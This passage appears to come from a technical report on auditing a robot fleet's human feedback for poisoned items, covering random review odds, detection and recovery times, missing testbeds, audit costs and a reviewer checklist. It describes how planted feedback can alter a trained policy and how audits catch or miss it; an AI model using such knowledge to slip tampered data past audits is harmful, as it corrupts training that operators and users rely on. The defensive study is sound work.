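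The company can still keep some things secret, such as its signing keys and which items it picks for random review. Random review works even against an attacker who knows about it. If reviewers check a random 10% of all items, regardless of score, an attacker who needs six false items has a 47% chance of having at least one reviewed.

In the last step, testers measure persistence and recovery. They stop adding bad items but keep training and testing the policy, and record how long it takes to detect the attack and restore normal behaviour. Suppose they plant items in week 1, the audit finds them in week 3, and a policy without the bad behaviour passes its release tests in week 5. In a real attack, the example fleet would have returned about 40,000 more feedback items by then, many of them from robots running the altered policy.

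### The lack of a shared testbed

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues noted a lack of reusable testbeds for feedback. Benchmarks at the time measured unsafe actions, but not the poisoning of feedback or how long a system takes to recover. Individual teams have demonstrated poisoning attacks in their own set-ups, so their results are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues call for standard limits on the amount of poisoning, standard triggers and standard measures of the damage to later training.

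No such testbed appears to have come out by early December 2026. Several new collections, including *FailBench*, test reward models for accidental errors rather than tampering. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled with the state of the task and the evidence the camera provides. Some of its tests separate the condition that deserves credit from the cues that usually accompany it. *D&A* (2026) offers a smaller set of 14 tasks for a two-armed robot, with ten wordings of each instruction. An auditor could use it to check whether rewording an instruction alone changes a model's output.

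A company could build a partial testbed by altering labels in these collections, because the correct labels are known. This could test how well an audit compares labels with videos, but not how well it traces an account or recovers from an attack, because the collections do not simulate a fleet's user accounts, signatures or repeated rounds of training.

### The cost of strictness

At ten minutes an item, resolving 543 alarms would take about 90 hours a week, or more than two full-time jobs. Two independent checks would cut this to about 65 alarms and 11 hours. The company could avoid review altogether by rejecting every flagged item, but with a single check it would lose 11 good items for every tampered one it removed. That makes sense only if a tampered item does more than 11 times as much harm as losing a good one, which is probably true for items about knives, but not for items about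 folding towels.

A strict audit can also delay the repair of real faults. Suppose a software update makes the invented fleet's grippers close too hard, and customers start taking over whenever a robot picks up a glass. These corrections differ from earlier ones, so an audit that searches for unusual items may hold many of them back. If one reviewer can resolve 240 alarms a week and the audit raises 543, about 1,200 alarms will be waiting after four weeks. A newly flagged correction would then wait about five weeks for review, while the robots continue to break glasses. Reviewing safety reports first would shorten the wait for the most urgent items.

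The overall false-block rate can hide the loss of rare corrections. If the audit wrongly blocked eight of the twenty items about a hand over the rack, the false-block rate for that situation would be 40%, but the overall rate would still be about 5%. A badly written rule can have the same effect. One checker that Song and colleagues tested rejected a stapler that the robot had correctly placed on a mat because the stapler was turned by 5°, even though the instruction did not mention the angle. An audit with a rule like that would discard good feedback every time the situation came up.

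### What a reviewer should ask for

Before calling the invented company's audit adequate, an outside reviewer should ask for the following evidence:

- The catch rate and false-block rate for each point of entry and each kind of situation, with the number of items behind each rate. Catching 45 of 50 planted items is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 78% to 97%.
- How the company established the correct answers, and how often two people agreed on them.
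- The number of planted items that both checks missed, and a list of the cameras, models and people that the checks have in common.
- The results of a test by a team that knew how the audit works.
- The behaviour of policies trained with and without the planted items, and with and without the audit.
- The time to detection and the time to recovery in a full rehearsal, including a rollback.
- The weekly hours of review, the longest wait for a decision and the number of good items lost, with rare situations counted separately.
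- The date of the last full test, and any changes since then to the audit, the reward model or the policy.
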